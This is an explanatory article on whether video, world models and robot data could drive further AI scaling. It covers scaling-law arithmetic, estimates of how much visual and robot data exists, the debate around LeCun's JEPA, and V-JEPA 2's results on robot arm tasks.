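# Video, World Models and Robot Data as the Next Source of Scaling in AI

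## What would it mean for video or robot data to drive AI progress?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, owe most of their abilities to predicting enormous amounts of human text and practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. A number of laboratories and start-ups now expect further improvement to come from video, simulated environments generated by neural networks, and recordings of robots at work. More text and computing power made language models better at a rate that engineers could forecast, and these groups hope that footage of the physical world will do the same. Judging that comparison requires a fairly exact understanding of how text improved the models.

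### How text became a driver

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Software cuts text into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher its loss, which is the measure of its error. An algorithm then slightly changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Video cut into patches can be used without labels in the same way, which explains much of the optimism about video.

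A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts how the loss falls as training grows. A common form is

L(C) = E + (k/C)^β

where C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model could not always name the next word. The other term is the reducible part, which more compute can remove; k sets its scale and β how steeply it falls.

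If β is 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63, a cut of 37%. In a made-up but plausible example, a model with an irreducible loss of 1.7 and a reducible loss of 0.5 would go from a total loss of 2.2 to about 2.02. Each halving of the reducible part requires 32 times as much compute, so two halvings require about 1,000 times the original amount.

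Training compute is C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because each token requires about 2N operations on the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction, and 4N on the backward pass, when the algorithm works out how to change each parameter (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*). Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

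The same budget could buy a bigger model and fewer tokens, or the reverse. Compute-optimal training is the split that gives the lowest loss. To find it, researchers usually start from the law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 for a model named Chinchilla, which gives each ingredient its own term:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

(This β is the exponent for data alone, not the β in the compute formula.) When the two exponents are about equal, it is best to grow parameters and tokens each as the square root of compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that both exponents are near one third. If so, since D grows as C^(1/2), the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), or about 32% for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the example above. Each tenfold increase in compute also requires roughly 3.2 times as many tokens.

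These curves can be surprisingly good at forecasting. Roberts and colleagues fitted one to small training runs, extrapolated to a run with 33 times the compute, and predicted its loss to within 1.1%. But a scaling law describes only one regime. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model, with slopes that can differ between experimental settings. A curve fitted to text may not hold for video, so video needs its own fitted curve.

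The second driver, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, came to prominence in 2024 and 2025 with "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a program, a checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method needs little new human writing, but it needs a checker that is fast and inexpensive to run, which physical tasks rarely have. In *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026), Vincent Sitzmann, a computer-vision researcher at MIT, says that rewarding a robot for physical learning is much harder than rewarding a program for winning at chess.

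### Why text might not be enough

In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, the amount of text needed doubles every year, and the supply is not growing that fast. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) projected that language models would use up the stock of public human text, some 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

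In the Chinchilla formula, if the amount of data D stops growing, B/D^β stops shrinking and in effect becomes part of the minimum loss, however large the model becomes. The real penalty may be larger. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on four small, fixed collections of text. The formula implies that having less text should raise the loss by the same amount for every model size, but in their experiments it raised the loss more for larger models.

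This is still some way from a hard limit, because developers can train on the same text several times or have a model rewrite it. With a fixed stock of 5 billion tokens, Roberts and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model got worse after three passes over the original text. Mixing in rewrites worked better than using the original text alone, even though the model that produced them was no larger and had learned from the same 5 billion tokens. Liu and Gore dispute the premise, arguing that once a collection is large and varied enough, pretraining is limited by the number of training steps rather than the amount of unique data. The other two papers do not refute this, because their collections are tiny by commercial standards. A limit on text seems to give developers a reason to look for other kinds of training data that can keep growing, but not to prove that AI needs them. Whether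 text-based progress has slowed is a separate question.

### Three meanings of "world model"

Much of the search for new data goes by the name "world models", a term with at least three meanings.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, defines a world model as what allows an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (podcast interview quoted in ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). Such a model is action-conditioned, meaning that its input includes the action about to be performed. Given a camera image of a mug on a table and the command "move the gripper five centimetres left", it should predict that the mug will tip over. A robot can use the model to predict the results of several commands and carry out the best one.

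Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, starts from the scene rather than the agent. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), she describes world models as learning "the statistical structure of space and time". Her examples include how light falls on surfaces, how a garden looks from a spot where nobody has put a camera, and how objects move when pushed.

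In its loosest usage, "world model" covers any system that generates convincing video. Li is wary of this usage and classifies systems by their output. A renderer produces pixels for people to look at, a simulator produces a scene's geometry and physics in a form other programs can compute with, and a planner produces actions. Under this scheme, video generators are renderers, as is Google's Genie 3, which draws a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. A rendered city may look flawless from a drone, but its geometry or physics may fail when someone tries to drive through it. Sitzmann has a similar complaint about memory. In a video model of Minecraft, a player could look at a mountain, turn away, and turn back to find it gone.

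All three usages describe a model that predicts how a scene or environment will change, often in response to an action, and "world model" without further qualification means only that. The differences still matter for data, because ordinary video shows what happened but doesn't record the commands that caused it or the weight and exact shape of objects. Renderers, the loosest sense of the term, have the most data. Li acknowledges that they can learn from all of internet video, while simulators and planners are short of 3D scenes and robot demonstrations.

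### The proposals

LeCun favours the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns from video by predicting a representation of the missing or future part rather than its pixels. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses to encode that part. AMI Labs explains that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, and a model that must reproduce all of it does poorly. For example, the flutter of each leaf on a tree can't be predicted, and most purposes don't require that detail.

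Interactive world generators instead produce video or 3D scenes that respond to what a user or an agent does. Their output serves as new data because an agent can practise inside it, in situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. World Labs' Marble, for example, turns text, images or video into explorable 3D environments and adds collision meshes, the solid outlines that a physics engine uses to detect when objects collide. There is no obvious limit to how much of this data can be generated, but its quality is limited by how accurately the generator reproduces physics, since an agent that practises in a world with wrong physics will learn wrong physics.

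Training on robot data is the most direct of the proposals, but the data is the slowest to gather. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while the robot records its camera footage and motor movements. These recordings pair observations with actions, which web video does not, but each one occupies a robot and usually a person. Cheaper substitutes include egocentric video, which people record from their own viewpoint while doing a task by hand.

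Investors have backed the idea heavily. AMI Labs announced $1.03 billion in funding in March (*Official launch*, 2026), at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg (*Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion in funding in February. In September, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock, a deal expected to close by the end of the year (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026).

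### A strong claim and a weak one

People who agree that these data matter can disagree completely about what they will do.

The strong claim is that video and physical experience will drive general capability, including the reasoning, planning and science that language models already do and might do better. AMI Labs holds that "real intelligence does not start in language", and *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) describes its aim as human-level reasoning and planning. LeCun goes further and regards large language models as a dead end, a view that *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports from a conference in July. That would make the new data necessary. A forecaster needs only the more modest claim that adding video to a system that already has text would improve its general abilities more than spending the same money elsewhere. This could be true even if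 LeCun is wrong about the dead end.

The weak claim is that these data will drive embodied skill, the ability to perceive and act in physical space. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave ABC News the example of picking up a coffee mug, which involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. A chatbot can do none of this. Hebert sees world models mainly as a faster and cheaper way to develop capable robots. Sitzmann expects embodied intelligence to take off as language models did, and says robotics is the "real reason" Google and others are spending so much on the technology.

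The weak claim would matter a great deal if true, because so much of the economy is manual work. But it is a different forecast from the strong claim, since robots that stack shelves well would not by themselves bring forward the date at which AI can do a scientist's job. People often present evidence for the weak claim as evidence for the strong one. Three tests help to distinguish the two.

Whether there is enough video or robot data depends on how much further training it can support, not on hours of footage, because a minute of a parked car teaches a model very little. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that images, video and audio together might triple the data available. If demand for tokens doubles every year, that would cover about nineteen months of growth.

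One test of whether video or robot data drives AI progress is whether performance improves predictably as the amount of data grows. Two data points showing improvement are not enough. The standard from text is a curve fitted to many training runs that then forecasts the result of a much larger run. The choice of performance measure also matters. A video model's loss may fall smoothly because the model gets better at predicting the texture of grass, while the robot that depends on it still drops objects as often as before.

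One test of whether video or robot data drive AI progress is transfer, meaning whether the gains reach tasks unlike those the data show. Transfer is not guaranteed even within text. Roberts and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens and varied only the mixture. Replacing all the ordinary educational web pages with versions rewritten by a model trained heavily on mathematics and code cut the error on code by about half and on mathematics by 40%. On general web text, a mixture with about a third of rewrites did best. The content of the training data strongly influenced which abilities improved, and video differs from algebra much more than one kind of web page differs from another.

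The cleanest evidence on transfer comes from an ablation, in which the model is trained with and without the video while everything else is held fixed. Ideally both versions use the same total compute, since the compute used for video could have been used for more text. How much the new task must differ from the training data depends on the claim. A robot that can work in a kitchen absent from its training data is a good result for the weak claim, but the strong claim requires improvement in proofs, programs and arguments.

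## How much usable video and robot data is there?

Video has no natural unit for comparison with text. Hours measure duration, bytes measure storage, and the number of tokens depends on how finely an engineer divides each frame. Researchers have used all three, and the choice can change the comparison by a factor of thousands.

### Converting video into tokens

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate starts with YouTube, which then held around 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds each. That makes 8.6 trillion seconds of video, which Epoch AI rounded up to 10 trillion for the whole internet. People take roughly a trillion photographs a year, so ten years of photography gives about 10 trillion images.

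The next step is an exchange rate. An efficient image encoder from 2024 represents a picture with 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 2^11 entries. A text token usually comes from a vocabulary of 2^16 entries, so it can carry 16 bits of information where the image token carries 11. Multiplying 32 by 11/16 gives 22 text-equivalent tokens per picture. Epoch AI used the same rate for a second of video, which amounts to treating a second of footage as worth one photograph. The visual stock is then

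(10 trillion + 10 trillion) × 22 = 440 trillion tokens

beside about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. Audio adds perhaps 50 to 100 trillion.

Adding data increases the training compute that can be used by a larger factor, because a bigger dataset also justifies a bigger model. The Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens (D) per parameter (N). Substituting N = D/20 into the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, gives C = 0.3D², so twice the data supports four times the compute and three times the data supports nine times. Epoch AI concludes that visual data would allow training runs ten times larger, which would require about three times as much data. But its central figures add only 440 trillion tokens to 500 trillion, which multiplies the data by 1.9 and the compute by 3.5, or by a little over four with audio included. That is about one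 year of growth if compute grows fourfold a year.

The number of tokens assigned to each image or second of video affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Epoch AI considered values from 2 to 290 and called the range "an extremely rough guess". The table repeats the calculation across that range.

| Tokens per image or second of video | Visual tokens (trillions) | Visual plus text (trillions) | Largest run compared with text alone |
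|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 540 | 1.2 times |
| 22 | 440 | 940 | 3.5 times |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 25 times |
| 100, after discarding 80% of the visual data | 400 | 900 | 3.2 times |
| 290 | 5,800 | 6,300 | about 160 times |

Heavy filtering of the video can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a generous exchange rate. Filtering on that scale is normal for text. FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, omits about 85% of the tokens originally collected. If developers filtered text and video equally hard, video would make up the same share of the data, but the total would shrink to a fifth and the largest possible training run to a twenty-fifth.

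Epoch AI's high-end scenario reaches about 20 quadrillion tokens, even after discarding 80% of the data. It assumes a combined 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each, plus 2 quadrillion tokens of text. It also assumes that the stock doubles by 2030 and that models train on all the remaining data ten times. Without the doubling and repetition, the total is 1.2 quadrillion.

Other estimates are much larger. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the world's video at 1,350 trillion text-token equivalents, 2.6 times the indexed web. The number comes from Villalobos and colleagues, whose paper is also Epoch AI work from 2024 and starts from nearly the same quantity of footage as the smaller estimate. YouTube users upload 500 hours of video a minute, or about 9.5 trillion seconds over ten years. Villalobos and colleagues then divided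 this by 0.07, which multiplies the stock by 14, because YouTube has about 7% of internet traffic and they assumed that it has a similar share of the content. The smaller estimate cites the same 7% as a reason to think that the rest of the internet does not hold much more video than YouTube.

The two papers also use different exchange rates. Villalobos and colleagues give 30 tokens per second in their text, but 1,350 trillion is what the calculation yields at 10:

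9.46 trillion seconds × 10 tokens ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,350 trillion tokens

At 10 tokens per second and without the division, YouTube would hold only 95 trillion tokens. The smaller estimates look safer, because traffic measures what people watch and download, not how much distinct footage exists, and Villalobos and colleagues themselves doubted that other platforms hold a larger quantity of varied and useful video. They also suggested that most of the useful information in a video may be in the speech, which has at most four or five tokens a second. Ten trillion seconds of continuous speech would be about 50 trillion tokens.

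Token counts from real systems do not settle how much video data there is, because they depend on how often a system samples frames. In experiments at Meta, Hwang and colleagues took one frame every five seconds and turned it into 576 tokens, or about 115 tokens per second of video. At 24 frames per second, the same encoder would have produced almost 14,000 tokens per second from the same scenes.

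All these estimates assume that a visual token is as useful to a model as a text token of the same size. Epoch AI acknowledged that research on transfer between kinds of data was too scarce to support a firm conclusion. The calculation also uses a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that comes from text. Vision appears to need more data per parameter than language, in which case the same stock would support a smaller training run. Using the full stock would also make the training mixture nearly half visual, whereas the multimodal models of 2024 used 10% to 40% image data.

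Later work has not made video alone look like a lasting solution. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, forecasts that multimodal and synthetic data together will make the shortage of text surmountable up to 2030. But it also reports that training datasets have been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, tripling the stock of data would delay a shortage by about 13 months. Forecasts of when visual data will run out are very uncertain. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives a range from 2030 to 2060.

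One clear advantage of video over text is that people can easily produce much more of it. Villalobos and colleagues noted that manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce more than a thousand times the web's current stock of video. Most of that footage would be of little use, since phone cameras spend much of their time in pockets.

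### A four-year-old and a language model

Yann LeCun argues that the visual world offers far more to learn from than these token counts suggest, and his best-known evidence is a small child. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, compared the two sides in bytes. A typical language model trains on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. Someone reading 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years. LeCun assumes that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry about one byte a second:

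16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 bytes

The child comes out slightly ahead. Two years earlier, in slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024) estimated that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the model. Those slides assumed 10 bytes per fibre per second and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each. The lead shrank mostly because LeCun lowered his estimate of how much data a nerve fibre carries, and partly because training sets grew. Popular accounts can also overstate how much text the comparison covers. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes the 10^14 bytes as all the text on the internet, but the indexed web holds about 17 times as much text as the training set in LeCun's slide.

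An obvious objection to measuring this data in bytes is that much of it is redundant. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, and so is most of what a child sees from one moment to the next. Epoch AI pointed out that an hour of high-definition video compresses to about a gigabyte, or some 0.2 megabytes a second, about a tenth of the 2 megabytes that a single high-resolution photograph takes. Video compresses this well because the software mostly records what has changed between frames. LeCun's figure for the optic nerve is 2 megabytes a second.

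The two methods give very different counts for the same footage. A child's 16,000 waking hours are 58 million seconds, which at 22 tokens a second is about 1.3 billion tokens, or one part in 24,000 of the language model's text. By LeCun's method, the footage and the text are about equal in size. Applied to the internet, his method would make the world's video more than 10,000 times as large as its text, while the token estimate makes them roughly equal.

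LeCun replies that self-supervised learning, the label-free prediction used in pretraining, exploits this redundancy. His argument has some merit, because a network can fill in a hidden patch of a video only if the visible patches carry information about it. Pure static has no redundancy, and a network would learn nothing from any amount of it. A child who sees a cup from a thousand slightly different angles has good evidence that cups are solid and three-dimensional.

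But this shows only that redundant data can be useful, which is not enough to support the comparison in bytes. If the hundredth hour recorded in the same kitchen repeats regularities that the first ten hours already showed, it adds many bytes but little knowledge. LeCun also conceded in an interview with James Manyika of Google, published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that self-supervised learning from video turned out to be "much harder than from text".

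A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests adding blind and deafblind people to the comparison. Someone blind from birth receives almost none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes and still learns to reason, plan and talk. This suggests that the volume of visual data is a poor explanation of human intelligence. It does not show that physical experience is dispensable, because that person still has touch, movement and usually hearing. The commenter adds that a fair comparison would also count the images that today's models train on.

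### The 100,000-year gap in robotics

The internet has plenty of video but no comparable store of robot experience. In the most quoted measure of this shortage, Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read and view the words and images that train a large vision-language model (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, 2025). LeCun's figures give a similar result, about 150,000 years for someone to read his 30 trillion tokens day and night. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots had taken just under a year to collect it. At that pace, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

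The figure works better as a measure of scale than as a forecast, because the pace of collection has already changed. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours (over 11 years) of real-world robotics data in one year. Generalist, a robotics company, has half a million hours, or 57 years, according to the investor newsletter *Would "The Great Parallel" for Embodied AI Come True?*. On Goldberg's scale, that would shrink the gap from 100,000-fold to less than 2,000-fold. But Generalist's hours come from people wearing inexpensive devices, not from robots. For robots under human control, the same newsletter reports 20,000 hours for LingBot-VLA, one of the largest open releases, which leaves the gap above 40,000-fold.

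Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Nobody knows whether it does, and *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the amount required as one of the field's key open problems. Experiments are needed to measure how much robots improve with each additional hour of data.

Variety matters as well as volume. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, accumulated 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Goldberg thinks the way forward is to put robots to work on narrow jobs, save the data they record, and move gradually to neighbouring tasks. That may well be right for warehouses, but data from sorting parcels contains very little about how to do laundry.

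Academic collections are far smaller. The best known, Open X-Embodiment, pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot in 2023. Such recordings are often short. In *EgoSteer* (2026), a project on robot hands, operators recorded 55,000 demonstrations in 187 hours, about 12 seconds each. At that length, a million recordings would total about 3,400 hours. *CausalWM* (2026), a world model for robots, combined 20 families of datasets into about 31,000 hours of human, robot and simulated recordings before cleaning. The largest part was Egocentric-10K, with 9,980 hours of first-person video. Many projects draw on the same few datasets, so adding up the totals in their papers would count some footage several times.

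Even the largest of these collections is tiny by the standards of general pretraining. Half a million hours at 22 tokens a second is about 40 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of a 15-trillion-token text dataset. There is too little robot data to improve general reasoning through volume, so any improvement would have to come from what the data contain.

### What an hour costs

An hour of usable teleoperation data costs (w + r)/f, where w is the teleoperator's hourly pay, r is the hourly cost of the robot and its workspace, and f is the share of recordings good enough to keep.

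The share f can be low. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful, partly because operators control the robot clumsily and usually cannot feel what it touches. *SiMDex* (2026), a study of two-handed industrial assembly, selected 12.4 hours of high-quality recordings from about 25 hours. Much of the rest came from early sessions, when the operators were still learning, so f should rise as they gain experience.

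A wearable camera removes most of r. If, to use invented figures, the person costs $20 an hour, the robot costs $10 an hour and half the recordings are kept, teleoperation costs $60 per usable hour, while recording with a camera of negligible price costs $40. The saving is modest if people are paid to perform for the camera, but large if they wear it during work they would do anyway. Recruiting people is also much easier than building robots. *Open-AoE* (2026) collected about 2,000 hours of video of manual tasks, more than ten times the teleoperated set in *EgoSteer*. More than 500 contributors filmed around four hours each in their own surroundings, using over 400 smartphones.

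### Footage without actions

The cheaper footage lacks the record of actions that comes with teleoperation. An ordinary video shows a hand closing around a glass, but not the joint angles or the force.

Egocentric datasets fall between these extremes. *Zeva-Ego* (2026), which trains robots partly on human video, separates datasets that include motion measurements from those that do not. EgoDex has roughly 830 hours of video filmed with Apple's Vision Pro headset, along with the tracked positions of the wearer's head, wrists and fingertips. EgoVerse also includes motion measurements, and its 1,362 hours show 2,087 people in 240 settings. Ego4D, listed at 3,000 hours in the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), is largely everyday footage without such tracking. Even with tracked data, engineers still have to translate human hand movements to a robot with different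 fingers and joints.

Software can estimate the missing motion afterwards. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) used 1,933 hours of egocentric video with hand positions. About 247 of those hours came from two untracked collections, Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. For those hours, an automatic system reconstructed the hands in 3D, worked out how the camera moved and cut the footage into separate actions.

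Goldberg does not expect computer vision to recover precise enough motion from two-dimensional video in the foreseeable future, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Engineers already use approximate motion recovered from video, so the practical dispute is about how much precision has to come from a robot's own data. Simulators can supply unlimited exact motions, though Goldberg considers their physics unreliable for handling objects.

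Web video is by far the largest supply, but it has no motion measurements. Some companies use it anyway, including Rhoda, a robotics start-up that pretrains on hundreds of millions of hours of it, according to *Would “The Great Parallel” for Embodied AI Come True?*. Each hundred million hours is about 4% of Epoch AI's count of video on the internet. Goldberg puts YouTube's total at 35,000 years of video, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 270,000. Goldberg's number is close to what users upload in a single year at 500 hours a minute.

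### Who can get at it

No single developer can use all the data counted in a stock estimate. For text, Epoch AI expected copyright to reduce the quality of developers' data more than the quantity, because newspapers and book publishers can sue or sell licences, while individual bloggers seldom have the means to sue. Much of the world's video, by contrast, is held by one company, Google, which owns YouTube. YouTube's terms of service forbid automated downloading without permission, so rivals cannot count its 14 billion videos as part of their own supply.

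Public footage also disappears. Hwang and colleagues worked from a published list of about 20 million YouTube videos and found only 17 million still online. Private recordings would add a great deal, but home video raises the same problems as private text. Villalobos and colleagues warned that training on private text would gravely violate users' privacy and that rival platforms each hold only part of it. A camera worn around the house also records everyone else who lives there.

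## How do predictive architectures learn from video, and what have they achieved?

Training by prediction has worked far better on text than on video, which LeCun attributes to predicting the raw data. Predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict representations instead. They have controlled robot arms since 2025, and in October 2026 researchers at Meta published a scaling law for a JEPA.

### The case against predicting pixels

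A language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each if they are equally likely to come next in a text, but a video model cannot do this for frames because nobody can list every possible next frame. Early video models therefore output a single frame, and training reduced its squared difference from the real one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right. The frame with the smallest expected error is the average of the two outcomes, which shows two half-transparent balls. The slides from LeCun's Brown lecture include blurry predictions of this kind from a paper he co-wrote in 2016.

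The expected error of such a model has two parts:

average of ‖y − f(x)‖² = average of ‖y − m(x)‖² + average of ‖m(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the footage so far, y is the real next frame, f(x) is the model's prediction and m(x) is the mean of all the frames that could follow. Training can reduce only the second part. The first part comes from whatever is unpredictable in the scene, which in a video of a street includes every leaf and every speck of camera noise. The path of an oncoming car affects far fewer pixels, so it has little influence on the loss.

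Newer video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible outcome rather than an average of many. But they still have to learn how leaves and camera noise vary, which takes up parameters and compute that could have gone into learning how cars move. This is the strongest version of LeCun's argument because it applies even when the generated video is sharp. He draws an analogy with science, which describes the world at many levels, from quantum fields through molecules and cells to societies. Each level leaves out most of the detail below it, which allows predictions further ahead. LeCun wants networks to learn their own level of description and predict at that level.

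### How the training works

The best-documented example is V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025). The software cuts a video clip into blocks 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames deep, so a 16-frame clip at 256 × 256 pixels gives 2,048 blocks. It then hides some of them. An encoder network turns each visible block into a representation. A smaller network, the predictor, uses these representations and the positions of the hidden blocks to predict the representation of each hidden block.

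To check the guesses, a second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. The loss is the distance between the guesses and that copy's output:

loss = ‖Pred(p, Enc(x)) − sg(Enc′(y))‖₁

In this formula, x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, p gives the positions of the missing blocks, and Enc′ is the second copy of the encoder. The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", a safeguard against the method's main danger.

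The encoder helps produce the targets that the predictor learns to match, so training can lower the loss by making those targets easier to predict. If the encoder outputs the same list of numbers for every clip, say all zeros, the predictor can always be right and the loss falls to zero, but the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a partial form, in which the representations vary in only a few directions and lose most of what the network could have recorded. Pixel prediction doesn't have this problem, because its targets are the original frames, which training cannot change.

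Stop-gradient means that the training algorithm treats the target as fixed. It adjusts the encoder and predictor to improve the guesses, but never adjusts the second copy of the encoder to make the target easier to guess. Instead, after each training step, the copy's parameters w′ become mw′ + (1 − m)w, where w are the main encoder's parameters. If m is 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder with each step.

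These two devices usually work, although a constant output would still give a loss of zero, and it is not well understood why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues point out in *LeWorldModel* (2026) that training with them does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity. Balestriero and LeCun compare designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

LeJEPA replaces them with a second term in the loss:

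loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

SIGReg is a penalty that is small when the representations of many inputs form a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction (an isotropic Gaussian). A collapsed encoder maps every input to the same point, which makes the penalty large. Measuring the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so the method picks random directions, projects the points onto each one and measures how far the result is from a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the projections match the target in every direction, the whole cloud matches it too. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, for several standard ways of using a representation, this shape gives the lowest error when the later task is unknown. Engineers have to tune only λ, the weight of the penalty.

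LeWorldModel, a small action-conditioned model with 15 million parameters, uses the same penalty, whereas its closest predecessor needed a loss with seven terms. LeWorldModel trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) applied the penalty to ordinary video and matched or beat a V-JEPA 2 model retrained on the same data, using 5.6 to 20.8 times less compute. Much of the saving came from discarding 95% of the blocks in each clip, which also raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, from 33.9% to 47.6%. This suggests that much of a video is redundant.

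LeVJEPA learns by making the representations of different crops of the same video clip similar. Every crop covers the same moments, so the model does not learn by predicting the future. Its efficiency supports LeCun's preference for working with representations, but is little evidence of whether predicting what happens next is a good way to learn.

### Planning by search

To choose its actions, a robot needs both a good description of the scene and an action-conditioned predictor, which predicts how a given action will change that scene. The predictor can forecast the effects of several actions in a row by using each prediction as the input for the next.

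To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder converts this picture and the current camera image into representations. The planner then looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises

‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖

where ẑ_H is the predicted representation after the last action and z_goal is the representation of the goal picture. The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method. It draws a large number of random action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and draws the next batch from around them. After several rounds the robot carries out the first action or first few actions, takes a new image and plans again, so that it can correct its mistakes.

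This procedure requires no reward and no training on the particular task, which is useful in robotics because few physical tasks have automatic checkers. It works less well for longer plans because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with each step. If a robot had ten possible moves at each step, there would be 1,000 three-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Prediction errors also accumulate, because each prediction builds on the one before.

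LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier world model that uses a large pretrained image encoder and about 200 times as many tokens per frame. Maes and colleagues compared the two on four simulated tasks. LeWorldModel did better at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target. It did slightly worse at handling a cube in 3D. It also did worse on the simplest task, moving between two rooms, possibly because such a simple environment has too little variety for the model's representations to spread evenly across many dimensions.

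Another experiment measured the model's "surprise", the gap between its predictions and what happened. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random position but did not rise significantly when one changed colour. The representation therefore seems to track objects' positions more closely than their appearance, as LeCun would hope.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

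In a much larger project, V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues trained encoders with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. That is a lot for one experiment, but only about 1/2,800 of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole internet.

The encoder was especially good at recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, a test that requires recognising how people move objects, it scored 75.3%, while the best of three leading image encoders scored 55.4%. It was slightly worse than those encoders at recognising objects in still pictures. Training on eleven times as many videos raised average accuracy across six tests by only one percentage point, and increasing the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added another 1.5 points. Each gain comes from comparing just two models, which is too few to establish a scaling law.

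For the robot experiments, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of teleoperated recordings of a Franka robot arm from DROID, a public collection. Each action was seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The team tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. They compared it with Octo, a robot controller that learns by imitating demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million recorded movements before the team trained it further on all of DROID. Each percentage below comes from 20 trials.

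| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

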